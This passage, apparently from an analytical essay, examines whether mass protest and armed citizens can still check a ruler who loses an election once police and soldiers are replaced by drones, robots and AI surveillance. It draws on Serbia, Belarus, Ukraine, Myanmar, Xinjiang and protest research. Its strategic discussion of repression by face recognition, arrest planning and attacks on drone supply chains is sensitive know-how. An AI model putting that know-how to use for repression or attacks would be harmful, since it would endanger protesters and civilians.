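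The cases loosely fit Chenoweth's rule that protest movements succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part. The protesters in Kyiv won with about 2% of the country's population. Belarus doesn't break the rule, because its protests fell short of the threshold of some 330,000 people. Bahrain is an exception. In 2011 far more than 3.5% of its small population protested against the monarchy, and the government crushed them. Its security forces came largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia. Venezuela is a likely second exception. Chenoweth writes that millions turned out against Maduro in 2017 and 2019, when the threshold was about a million in a country of about 30 million, but he stayed in power.

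Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, examined 565 finished campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and the campaign caused that outcome. Chenoweth's explanation is that larger and more varied movements have more ties to the people who keep a regime going, and are more likely to make soldiers, businesses and unions stop cooperating. Serbia's security forces, for example, stopped cooperating with the regime.

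Disputed elections often start civilian campaigns against rulers. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) named six recent cases in which civilians had won concessions, and four of them (Serbia, Madagascar, Georgia and Ukraine) followed a disputed election. A stolen vote seems to be one of the best signals for people to act together.

But people protest when they think a ruler is weak, and weak rulers fall more often anyway. In a hypothetical group of 100 regimes, half are weak and fall 60% of the time, and half are strong and fall 10% of the time, whether or not anybody protests. If crowds protest against 40 of the weak regimes and 10 of the strong ones, 25 of those 50 regimes fall, compared with 10 of the 50 without protests. Protest seems to more than double the risk to a ruler, even though it has no effect in this example.

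Chenoweth answers that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity, and that people called al-Bashir's regime immovable until it fell and weak only afterwards. Serbia supports the second point, because its regime didn't look weak in September 2000 either. The Crisis Group met voters there who preferred Kostunica but feared a crackdown if he won. The statistical claim is less secure. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the 2011 book by Chenoweth and Stephan that made the claim famous. They report that some of its results were misreported, that others change under modest and reasonable adjustments, and that factors left out of the models could account for the findings. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying nonviolence works much better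 than violence, though they don't claim that it backfires.

Hyde and Marinov's work on protest after elections has the same difficulty. They find that protest is more common after critical reports by foreign observers, as the signal view predicts. But observers are harshest about the crudest fraud, which would anger people even without observers.

Lists of disputed elections are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out rulers who conceded on election night, certain that the crowd would win and that the police would join it. If the threat of protest works best in those rulers' countries, the remaining cases make it look weaker than it is.

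Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. By Chenoweth's count, they worked 65% of the time in the 1990s and less than 34% of the time since 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower group, have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. Bangladesh is an exception. Its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in 2024 after army commanders decided that their soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce her curfew, and CIVICUS describes the election of February 2026 as the country's first credible one in almost two decades.

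Chenoweth mainly blames the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers rely too much on marches and social media and too little on strikes, and more than half of recent movements had a violent fringe, which helps governments justify repression. But governments may be causing the smaller crowds. Chenoweth also says that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and that online organising makes surveillance easier, and a government that finds the organisers in advance will face a smaller crowd. Tanzania's rulers acted even earlier, keeping the main challengers off the ballot so that there was no true result for anyone to prove. On election day they imposed a curfew and cut off the internet. The opposition says the security forces killed hundreds of people. Hassan took the oath five days after the vote.

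### The link that automated force would cut

A disputed election removes a ruler when somebody establishes the true result, enough people learn it at once, a crowd gathers, and the police and soldiers decide not to disperse it. Fearon's models assume that some fixed number of protesters can unseat the ruler, but two per cent of the population was enough in Kyiv and far too few in Minsk. In these cases the number needed depended mostly on how the police and soldiers responded.

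Automated force would remove the police and soldiers who could refuse orders to act against a crowd. CeSID could still copy the results posted on polling station doors, and crowds could still gather outside parliament. But Otpor's activists could no longer get to know police officers by being arrested, and Antonets would have no middle-ranking officers to telephone. A larger crowd can lead police to disobey by making them doubt that the ruler will survive, but it wouldn't make a machine any more likely to disobey. Bahrain's police, who had few ties to the protesters, are probably the closest human precedent.

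If security forces could not refuse orders, a crowd would keep only the power that doesn't depend on their refusal. In Serbia that power came chiefly from the strike at Kolubara, because the country needed the coal, and even there the police had a chance to break the strike and didn't. On 5 October Milosevic had 100,000 policemen, an army and the Red Berets, but too few of them were willing to fight for him.

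## Whether an armed population can deter a government with automated forces

Some of the men who marched on Belgrade in October 2000 had guns, but they won because most of the police didn't want to fight. If machines had guarded the roads, the marchers would have had little to rely on but their guns. Some Americans have long argued that a ruler won't dare to seize power where millions of people own weapons, an argument that doesn't depend on soldiers disobeying orders.

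### Madison's arithmetic

In January 1788, James Madison wrote *Federalist, no. 46* to help persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. The Constitution's opponents feared that the new federal government would build up an army and crush the states. Madison called this fear extravagant but worked out what would happen if it came true. He reckoned that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 men at most. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens.

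That is 17 to 20 citizens for every soldier. In the simple contest formula, which multiplies numbers by weapon effectiveness, the army would need weapons 17 to 20 times as effective to have an even chance. Under Lanchester's rule, where strength grows with the square of numbers, the figure is about 280 to 400 times. In 1788 both sides would have carried much the same muskets. Even if two thirds of the militia had stayed home, the rest would have outnumbered the soldiers more than five to one.

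Madison's militia had officers chosen from its own ranks and took direction from state governments that people trusted. He was less sure that weapons alone would be enough. He wrote only that it was "not certain" Europe's subjects would fail to overthrow their rulers if they were armed. If they also had local governments and militia officers of their own, he thought they would succeed quickly. His argument therefore relies on an organised rival with its own chain of command, much as the turn-taking view does.

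Madison also assumed that voters would never pay for a powerful army year after year. Kopel, in his commentary *Federalist No. 46*, thinks Madison was right about this for roughly a century and a half. The United States still keeps within Madison's limit, since its 1.3 million active troops are about 0.4% of the population. The biggest change has been in the weapons.

### Rifles against a modern army

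Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force colonel and military lawyer, wrote the most thorough attack on the argument in 1995, when private militias were spreading across the United States. His *Revolt of the Masses* reports that 80 million Americans were then said to own 222 million firearms. That would be more than 50 gun owners for each of the about 1.5 million active troops, a higher ratio than Madison's. But many of the guns were antiques or broken, and many owners couldn't or wouldn't fight. If one owner in a hundred had turned out, the soldiers would have outnumbered them almost two to one. George Washington, who had commanded both militia and regular troops, thought that no militia would ever acquire "the habits necessary to resist a regular force".

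Dunlap argues that the guerrillas who beat great powers, whom supporters of the argument often cite, never did it with personal weapons alone. The Afghans were losing ground to the Soviet army until the United States gave them anti-aircraft missiles. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese fired more than 130,000 rounds at the French from over 200 heavy guns and mortars, and in 1975 South Vietnam fell to 22 North Vietnamese divisions with tanks. The Taliban, who outlasted the American army in 2021, are a harder case for him because they had little heavy equipment. But they did much of their killing with home-made bombs, and the Americans could go home, unlike a government fighting in its own country.

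The US Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) makes the same concession about weapons. The court struck down Washington's handgun ban by five votes to four and held that the constitutional right to bear arms belongs to individuals. It accepted that a militia as effective as those of the eighteenth century would now need sophisticated arms that few people own, and that perhaps "no amount of small arms could be useful against modern-day bombers and tanks". It said this couldn't change the meaning of the right. The majority was interpreting a legal text and considered self-defence central to it, so it didn't need to decide whether rifles can deter a tyrannical government.

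The ruling protects weapons in common use and lets governments ban "dangerous and unusual" ones. Restoring Madison's balance would therefore require weapons that the ruling doesn't protect. Justice Stevens's dissent, which Teaching American History's *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) reprints in part, is closer to Madison on one point. Stevens thought the amendment's ultimate purpose was to protect the states' share of power, and Madison relied on state governments to lead the militia.

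### Making repression expensive

In the more careful version of the argument, citizens need only do enough damage to make seizing power not worthwhile, even if they would lose the fight. In the earlier example, a ruler whose army would win 95% of the time stayed in office when unrest would do 40 worth of damage and left when it would do 70. Armed citizens could add the other 30 through sniping and ambushes.

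Dunlap objects that the best examples of this kind of deterrence are colonial wars, in which a distant government decided that the territory wasn't worth the expense, whereas a domestic ruler has nowhere to withdraw to and will use everything he has. He also doubts that tyrants make such calculations at all, citing Hitler and Saddam Hussein. Finally, he argues that citizens who expect heavy losses may give in before the ruler does. By his figures, the Warsaw uprising of 1944 killed more than twenty Poles for every German soldier, the Algerian war seven rebels for every French soldier, and the fighting in Chechnya in 1995 more than four Chechens for every Russian.

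His doubt about whether tyrants calculate goes too far. If it were right, no threat would move a ruler who had lost an election, yet Marcos and Jammeh both left when their prospects collapsed, though it also helped that other countries took them in. Later events also weakened his Chechen example. He cited the Russian capture of Grozny in early 1995 to show what heavy weapons can do, but in August 1996 the rebels retook the city and Russia agreed to withdraw its troops. Russia came back in 1999 and won, so the deterrent lasted about three years.

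Dunlap is more convincing about which side gun owners would take. He argues that a ruler clever enough to seize power in a large country would give the takeover "a pretense of legality", and that many law-abiding gun owners would then support him. A disputed election would almost certainly provide that pretense, because the loser will say that the vote was stolen. Switzerland, which defenders of the argument often cite, is weak evidence either way. Dunlap thinks the Swiss escaped invasion in the Second World War by making munitions for Germany, though he concedes in a footnote that another scholar took the size of Germany's planned invasion force as a sign of healthy respect for the Swiss.

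### Orwell's rule and the cheap drone

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay of October 1945, George Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He wrote that the age of the musket and the rifle was the great age of democracy, and that every military development since had favoured the state. He thought only a way of fighting that didn't depend on huge industrial plants might reverse this.

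Orwell's rule fits history only loosely. Longbows didn't bring democracy to medieval England, and the kings of Prussia ruled with muskets. In the last half-century, cheap Kalashnikov rifles have spread through some of the least democratic places. Orwell did limit the rule, writing that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it".

Small drones look like the weapon Orwell was hoping for. One that carries a grenade or a small warhead can cost a few hundred dollars, and people can assemble it in a garage. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, and they regularly destroy armoured vehicles worth millions. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched 117 drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia and wrecked a number of bombers, which Orwell listed among the tyrannical weapons.

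But Russia quickly found ways to counter Ukraine's drones. It jammed their radio links, built enormous numbers of its own drones, and set up special units to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. When both sides began steering drones through thin optical cables, which nobody can jam, both hung nets over their supply roads. A $500 drone that destroys a $2 million tank helps the poorer side, but when the target is another $500 drone, the side with fifty times the money can buy fifty times as many. Ukraine could keep up because it has a treasury, factories and allies, which a resistance movement usually lacks.

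Myanmar is a closer case, because its war followed an election. In November 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party won by a landslide. The army alleged fraud, seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters, and some of its opponents took up arms. They had few guns, so they made their own and modified commercial drones to drop bombs. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies in the north-east used drones to bomb outposts before overrunning them. In August 2024 the alliance captured the army's regional headquarters in Lashio.

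The army then caught up by acquiring drones and jammers, many of them Chinese, and beginning conscription in 2024. China put pressure on the northern rebels, and one group handed Lashio back in April 2025. The army retook the town of Nawnghkio that July and Kyaukme in October, and in late December it began a phased election without Suu Kyi's party. Drones weren't the only cause of either side's gains, since the ethnic armies also had artillery and decades of experience. The army needed tens of thousands of conscripts, so it was far from automated.

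Cheap drones, then, have helped resistance movements for a year or two at a time. Most of the motors, cameras and batteries come from large factories, mainly in China, so a government that controls the border or has influence with the supplier can cut off these parts. The drone is cheap in Orwell's sense, but it depends on the industrial plants that he thought a democratic weapon should do without.

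### Guns and democracy across countries

Von Knebel reports little correlation worldwide between civilian gun ownership and democracy, though heavily armed countries should be democratic more often if armed citizens kept rulers in check. Switzerland and Finland have many guns and regular elections, but Yemen is among the most heavily armed countries and has never voted a president out. Japan has hardly any guns and is a democracy.

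Von Knebel cites a comparison that puts Libya at 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, under Muammar Gaddafi, and describes Iraqis as similarly well armed. Neither population removed its ruler alone. In March 1991, after Saddam Hussein's defeat in Kuwait, rebels and deserting soldiers seized most of Iraq's provinces. His loyal units crushed them within weeks, using tanks and helicopters. The Kurds in the north kept their territory only once foreign aircraft protected it. In March 2011, Gaddafi's columns had reached the edge of Benghazi when Western aircraft stopped them. Two months earlier, people in neighboring Tunisia had driven out their president with almost no guns.

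This is fair evidence that private guns aren't enough to bring down a ruler who has loyal troops and aircraft. It is weaker evidence on whether they deter one, because a ruler who is deterred never attacks, so there is no war to study. Rulers also decide who may own guns. A frightened dictator disarms his people, which makes guns and freedom appear together even if guns do nothing, while a dictator who arms friendly tribes weakens that pattern. The totals don't measure organisation, which Madison thought mattered more than the weapons. A country may also need different things to win democracy than to keep it.

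### When the losses are machines

Much of the damage a ruler suffers from repression comes from the deaths of his own soldiers. Each death means a funeral, and perhaps a few deserters or a village that stops sending recruits. Suppose soldiers' deaths accounted for 35 of the 70 units of damage facing the ruler in the example. If machines did the fighting and that part shrank to 5, the total would fall back to 40, and he would stay in power.

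Machines also greatly increase the number of rebels who must die to end a war. Suppose the government's supporters would turn against the war after 2,000 deaths on their own side, and the rebels lose four people for every soldier they kill, roughly Dunlap's ratio for Chechnya. The rebels would have to lose 8,000 people to end the war. Now suppose nine out of ten rebel successes destroy a machine instead of killing a soldier, and each success still takes four rebel lives. The rebels would then have to lose 80,000 people to kill 2,000 soldiers. They would also destroy 18,000 machines, but at $2,000 apiece these would cost $36 million to replace, which almost any government can afford.

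Soldiers from the same towns as the rebels also help them by warning relatives and deliberately missing, and some sell ammunition. Dunlap notes that rebels have routinely armed themselves with weapons captured from government troops, as the Viet Cong mostly did in South Vietnam. Rebels can fire a captured rifle, but they may be unable to use a captured drone because the army can lock it with codes.

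An armed rising against human soldiers has a serious drawback, because a conscript who might have refused to fire on a peaceful crowd has every reason to shoot back at people who shoot at him. A rising against machines doesn't have this drawback, since there is nobody to win over, but that doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

In 1995 Dunlap was not worried about tyranny, because complicated weapons need educated soldiers who can think for themselves, and he expected such soldiers to be of little use to a despot. He argued that the sophistication that defeats armed amateurs may therefore give the protection the founders wanted from firearms. Automation could leave amateurs as helpless as he said while removing many of the educated soldiers he relied on.

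### What the rebels could still reach

The best reply is that a robot army depends on factories to build the machines, power stations to charge them, and technicians who repair them and go home at night. Suppose a government loses 1,000 drones a week and makes 1,500. Shooting down a few dozen more each week would barely slow the fleet's growth, but destroying a factory that makes 1,000 a week would cause the fleet to shrink by 500 a week. The trucks near the Russian air bases show that small weapons can reach large targets far behind the front, although a state intelligence service spent about a year and a half preparing that attack.

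Dunlap gives reasons to doubt this kind of strategy, citing the historian Martin van Creveld's view that developed countries have too many spare routes and networks for isolated attacks to disable them, and that governments promptly replace leaders who are killed. Van Creveld was writing about whole countries, and a new drone force might have fewer backups than a road network. But a government can import machines and give its bases their own generators, and a blackout would affect hospitals before those bases. Killing technicians and clerks might frighten some into resigning, but it would also give the rest a reason to want the ruler to win, as the beatings in Minsk probably did for the police.

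The rebels would also have to stay hidden while they planned. Dunlap warned in 1995 that security forces could monitor payments, travel and communications. Software that analyzes all these records together would make hiding even harder, and an attack on a factory takes more planning than an ambush.

### Armed losers

An armed population can also overturn an honest election. Suppose a candidate wins by 60 to 40, but 60% of the loser's supporters own guns and only 20% of the winner's do. Out of every 100 voters, the loser has 24 armed supporters and the winner has 12. Widespread gun ownership would then help the loser intimidate the lawful winner.

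Armed private groups have used force against elected governments. In November 1898 a large force of armed white men in Wilmington, North Carolina, killed Black residents, burned a Black-owned newspaper and forced the elected mayor and aldermen to resign. Neither the state government nor the president restored them to office. In Libya, weapons that had helped to bring down Gaddafi stayed in private hands. After Islamist parties did badly in the parliamentary election of June 2014, militias allied with them seized the capital and revived the old parliament, leaving the country with two governments.

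The lawyer Dennis Henigan objected for a related reason in *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991), arguing that the theory amounts to a general right of armed insurrection against the government. Dunlap would allow rebellion, if at all, only once peaceful ways of changing the government have stopped working. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't help much after a disputed election, because each side believes the other has just broken the peaceful process.

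## How much coercion machines can do and how many people it still takes

In late 2026, machines could watch a city, recognise faces in a crowd and, on a battlefield, kill soldiers in great numbers. But a ruler who refused to leave office would still have needed thousands of people to close streets, arrest opponents and keep the machines working. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where a shortage of soldiers has led to extensive automation, and from police forces that have begun to use robots and drones.

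### Danger, staffing and refusal

The Zozulia, a Ukrainian attack drone about the size of a small car, keeps its crew farther from danger but still needs a crew. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (2026) describes a night launch in southern Ukraine. A team assembled the drones, tested the engines, armed the warheads, lifted each drone onto a catapult and took shelter in a dugout. Pilots who could be anywhere in Ukraine then flew them over satellite internet. One crew member, who spent years flying smaller drones much closer to the front, says the work is a lot easier now. But people still have to assemble, arm, launch and fly the weapon, and any of them could refuse. Refusing may even be easier for a pilot in a quiet control room than for a soldier under fire, though the pilot never meets the people he attacks.

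Fewer people are needed when one pilot can fly several drones. In February 2026 a Ukrainian commander said one pilot could run three (Military Times, *'We don't have infantry'*, 2026). By August a National Guard unit had attributed a raid by five bombers to a single operator (Mukhina, *One pilot, five bombers*, 2026). The Ukrainian company Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 (The Straits Times, *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*). Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 drones over his capital day and night, with pilots working in three shifts. He needs 3,000 pilots if each flies one drone, 600 if each flies five, and 120 if each flies 25. He could probably find 120 loyal people in almost any police force, but each pilot who refused would then ground 25 drones.

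Fewer people can refuse when the machine chooses its own target, even if the crew stays the same size. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* (2026) describes the V2U as identifying and selecting targets independently. The person who launches the drone can still refuse to launch it, but can't refuse to kill a particular person because he doesn't know whom the drone will find.

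Progress also varies a great deal between the jobs that make up coercion. In late 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Task | In use | In trials or small numbers | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a population | Cameras, police drones | Robot patrols | Checking alerts, maintaining equipment |
| Identifying opponents | Face recognition, software that reads messages | Drones that follow a suspect automatically | Deciding whom to act against |
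| Dispersing a crowd | Remotely flown drones that drop tear gas | Several drones per operator | Cordons and most of the tear gas |
| Arresting and holding people | Electronic ankle tags | Robots that patrol beside officers, without powers of arrest | Nearly everything |
| Controlling territory | Armed drones, mines, remotely controlled guns | Robot assaults, coordinated swarms | Searching and holding ground, choosing most targets |
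| Supply and repair | Ground robots that carry cargo and wounded soldiers | Groups of cargo drones under one operator | Loading, repairs, manufacture |

### Watching people and picking out opponents

Watching is the easiest task to automate. The Los Angeles police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against immigration raids in January 2026 and 32 times over an anti-Trump rally in March, according to flight records in IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* (2026). The manufacturer says the drones can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet away, and its chief executive has demonstrated that two operators can fly eight of them.

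Software can also do much of the monitoring. Griselda, a Ukrainian system that analyses intercepted Russian communications, replaces 99% of the human work of transcribing and interpreting them, according to its founder. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified such manufacturers' figures. If Griselda's figure is even roughly right, a secret police force would need far fewer people to read its citizens' messages, and fewer clerks would be able to warn friends who were being watched.

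A system like this produces a list, and someone has to act on it. In New Delhi, changes to the electoral rolls helped set off protests. The police fed pictures from drones, street cameras and officers' body cameras into face-recognition software and detained organisers, often before demonstrations could form. Even so, thousands of paramilitary police reinforced the cordons, according to Defence24's *Drones, AI and troops in New Delhi*.

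Xinjiang, in western China, is the most extreme case. A leaked official bulletin reports that in one week of June 2017 the region's police data platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and jailed 706. Software produced the list, but officers and guards had to question, transport and guard the people on it. The government expanded its security staff along with its surveillance. Researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 advertisements for police and security jobs in Xinjiang in about a year, many times the earlier rate.

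### Clearing streets and making arrests

On 15 August 2026, police in Chandigarh, in northern India, used a drone to drop tear gas on marchers, some of whom carried swords. The operator stood at a safe distance and could turn the drone back if civilians were at risk. Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* reports that the police used 100 shells that day and threw most of them by hand. They also had a three-layer barricade, and at least eight officers were hurt.

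In Tirana, Albania's capital, protesters brought down at least one police drone during a march on 28 November 2026 and smashed it in the street (Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026)). Videos appear to show drones dropping gas into the crowd, although UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) notes that officials had not confirmed it. The police also used water cannons. A drone can make a street unpleasant, but the crowd can come back unless people or barriers keep it out.

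China's police robots are the best known, but they do very little policing. The company SUPCON put 15 of them on traffic duty in Hangzhou in May 2026 and says nearly 50 are working in about eight cities. They make the standard hand signals and warn cyclists who aren't wearing helmets. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that they have no guns. When people ignore the warnings, the robots send a record to the traffic police, and a human officer decides what to do, according to Kurir's *Ne pišu kazne i ne hapse, ali sve vide* (2026).

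Hangzhou's police say the robots have cut the pressure on their staff by 30 to 50% at main junctions in peak hours (LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026)). That would be a substantial reduction, but it covers only a few junctions and one of the simplest police jobs, in a country with around two million police officers. Bantian, a district of Shenzhen, has opened a robotic police station with humanoid robots, robot dogs and patrol vehicles, though the authorities say the machines will assist officers, not replace them (NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026)).

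Arrest is the hardest task to automate, because somebody has to get through a door, find a person who may be hiding or struggling, and take that person away alive. Holding people at home is easier to automate. In November 2025 Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, used a soldering iron on his ankle tag. The tag set off an alert, but police officers had to go to his house and take him into custody.

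Surveillance can still reduce the number of officers a ruler needs for arrests. Suppose face recognition gives him the names and addresses of 500 organisers, and a team of four officers can make two arrests a night. Then 100 officers can arrest all 500 in ten nights. At the same pace, the nearly 7,000 arrests in the first four days of the Belarusian protests would have taken 3,500 officers. With a good list, a ruler needs far fewer officers to obey him and can choose which ones to ask.

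### Controlling territory

In parts of Ukraine, defenders now rely mainly on drones and mines to stop an enemy. Military Times reports 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, when drones accounted for more than 80% of the targets that Ukraine destroyed. Censor.NET's *In field of FPV drones, Defence Forces outnumber Russian Federation* reports that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the total for May 2026 at nearly 180,000 verified targets. That is more than twice the 2025 monthly average, if both figures count the same things. Both figures come from one side in the war. In some sectors, no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

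Ground robots can occupy a position too. In late 2025 a Ukrainian unit kept one remotely controlled machine gun at a front-line post for 45 days with no soldiers beside it, according to its officers. But people had to reload and maintain it every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*), which means about 22 service visits in addition to the operator's work. If a post like this normally takes three soldiers, and operators watch the gun in three eight-hour shifts, the robot doesn't reduce the labour needed, though it does save soldiers' lives.

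Attacks without infantry have had mixed results. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position and that the soldiers in it had surrendered. In November Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without any soldiers, to attack Russian lines, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). A former American paratrooper told Military Times that unmanned systems "cannot hold ground alone".

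Ukraine's drones control a strip of land by hitting nearly everything that moves there, so the strip empties. This would not suit a ruler who wants to control his own capital, because he needs people to go to work and pay taxes there. He could frighten the city with drones, but he would still need officials and police to run it.

### The people behind each strike

The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. Lazar's Group, the Ukrainian National Guard unit that flies the bombers, has about 1,700 people. It keeps a ground crew every 10 kilometres along the front and a reconnaissance team every 20. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, also count the volunteers, charities and drone schools that support the soldiers as part of "the crew".

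A growing drone force can mean more drone soldiers. Russia's drone units grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, with a target of 168,000, according to the Ukrainian commander Robert Brovdi in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Syrskyi says only 14,500 people had joined such units under contract since January, about 21% of the annual plan. If both are right, many of the other new members presumably came from elsewhere in the army. The pilots are also at risk, and Ukraine says it struck around 10,000 positions of Russian drone operators in May.

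Drone crews produce more hits per person than other soldiers. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5% of military personnel but account for 35% of hits on enemy targets. That is 14 times the military's average per person, though the figure leaves out the contribution of the soldiers who protect and supply the crews.

Better software raises the figure further. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew that flies ten drones a day would then hit seven or eight targets instead of one or two, without losing any of its members.

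The same study finds that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Short training matters at least as much for replacing soldiers who refuse orders as it does for efficiency. A ruler whose pilots refuse to attack a crowd has to bargain with them if training new ones takes months, but he can dismiss them and look for others if it takes an afternoon.

Workers who make the machines could probably do less to block coercion by refusing to work than the scale of production suggests. If assembling a small drone takes two hours, the 4.5 million that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 would take nine million hours, or a year's work for about 5,000 full-time workers. The Chinese workers who make many of the parts have no particular reason to care who won an election in another country. Their government may care, and CSIS reports that China has banned sales of key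 drone components to Ukraine.

Whoever runs the communications also holds a veto. In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using. According to the Kyiv Independent, this affected everything from battlefield command to drone teams. A ruler who depends on such a network would need its owner's cooperation, which voters can't easily influence.

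Supply is the task ground robots are taking over fastest. They completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). One operator can now send out a whole group of cargo drones and take manual control only in the final minutes. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month this way. In both cases, people still pack the loads, charge the batteries and repair the machines that return.

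### Research on repression, protest and coups

The strongest study of face recognition and protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China with government purchasing contracts and found that local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, they used the weather, because people protest more on fine days and the weather doesn't depend on how angry people are or on what the police have bought. In places that had already bought more of the technology, fine weather led to a smaller increase in protests. But the study measures unrest through news reports, and a government that is good at surveillance may also be good at keeping protests out of the news.

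Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) studies Chinese counties, which acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. It compares how counties changed after getting the systems with how other counties changed over the same period. Surveillance was associated with more arrests of political activists, more spending on public security and less on public services. Xu argues that a government that can identify its few determined opponents has less need to keep everyone content. The rise in security spending also suggests that surveillance gave the police more to do, as in Xinjiang.

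The best estimates for remotely operated weapons come from the American drone campaign against insurgents in Pakistan, which Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019). The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had seen about 21 a month the year before. The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole drop, and Mir and Moore think insurgents changed their behaviour because they expected to be found. A ruler may not be able to deter protest organisers in the same way, because a protest movement can grow by being seen, while the insurgents had to hide in order to fight. Seven million Americans marched on 18 October 2025, although many of them worried about drones and face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Surveillance shadows No Kings protests*.

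No country has yet had an automated force that could carry out or stop a coup, so the evidence on coups is indirect. Erica De Bruin has found that coups are more likely to fail where rulers have set up presidential guards or other forces outside the army, but that creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, presumably because army officers resent the rival. A robot force under the president's personal control could provoke the same reaction while the army was still made up of human soldiers.

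This research supports only the claim that surveillance helps governments that already have willing police. None of it covers machines that replace the people who make arrests or fire on crowds.

### How fast the number of people could fall

The case for rapid change starts with Ukraine's shortage of willing soldiers. Fedorov said in January that around 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers were absent without leave and about two million men were evading mobilisation. This refusal to fight is one reason the army is replacing soldiers with machines. The Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026). Competition with Russia is another reason. Anton Melnyk, an investor in Ukrainian defence companies, warned in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) that if Ukraine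 and its partners don't master autonomy first, the enemy will. Rich countries have a further motive, because protecting their soldiers is so expensive. When Iran shot down an American fighter in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

Sceptics point to the machines' failures. In the winter of 2025–26, temperatures of minus 20 froze cameras and drained batteries in flight, and crews smeared lard on their drones to get them airborne. Supply is also limited. Replacing most front-line logistics would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year, while Ukraine contracted for about 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* (2026). Even Alex Fink, the chief executive of Swarmer, which sells drone swarms, told AFP that nobody can yet trust the technology to decide which targets matter, and that people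 should stay in control.

Commanders have their own reasons to hesitate before replacing soldiers with machines, because an officer is responsible for what his weapons hit and loses influence when he loses troops. But they hesitate least where they have run out of soldiers.

I think the sceptics are right about the next few years of war and less clearly right about internal control. Most of the machines' failures in Ukraine happen under jamming, artillery and attack by other drones. Protesters have almost no such weapons, so equipment too fragile for the front could work well over a city square. Its use at home is limited because the work needs more judgement and because a government with plenty of police has no shortage for machines to fill. A ruler who begins to doubt his police would have a shortage, and might start buying machines well before he lost an election.

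## Binding automated security forces to the winner of an election

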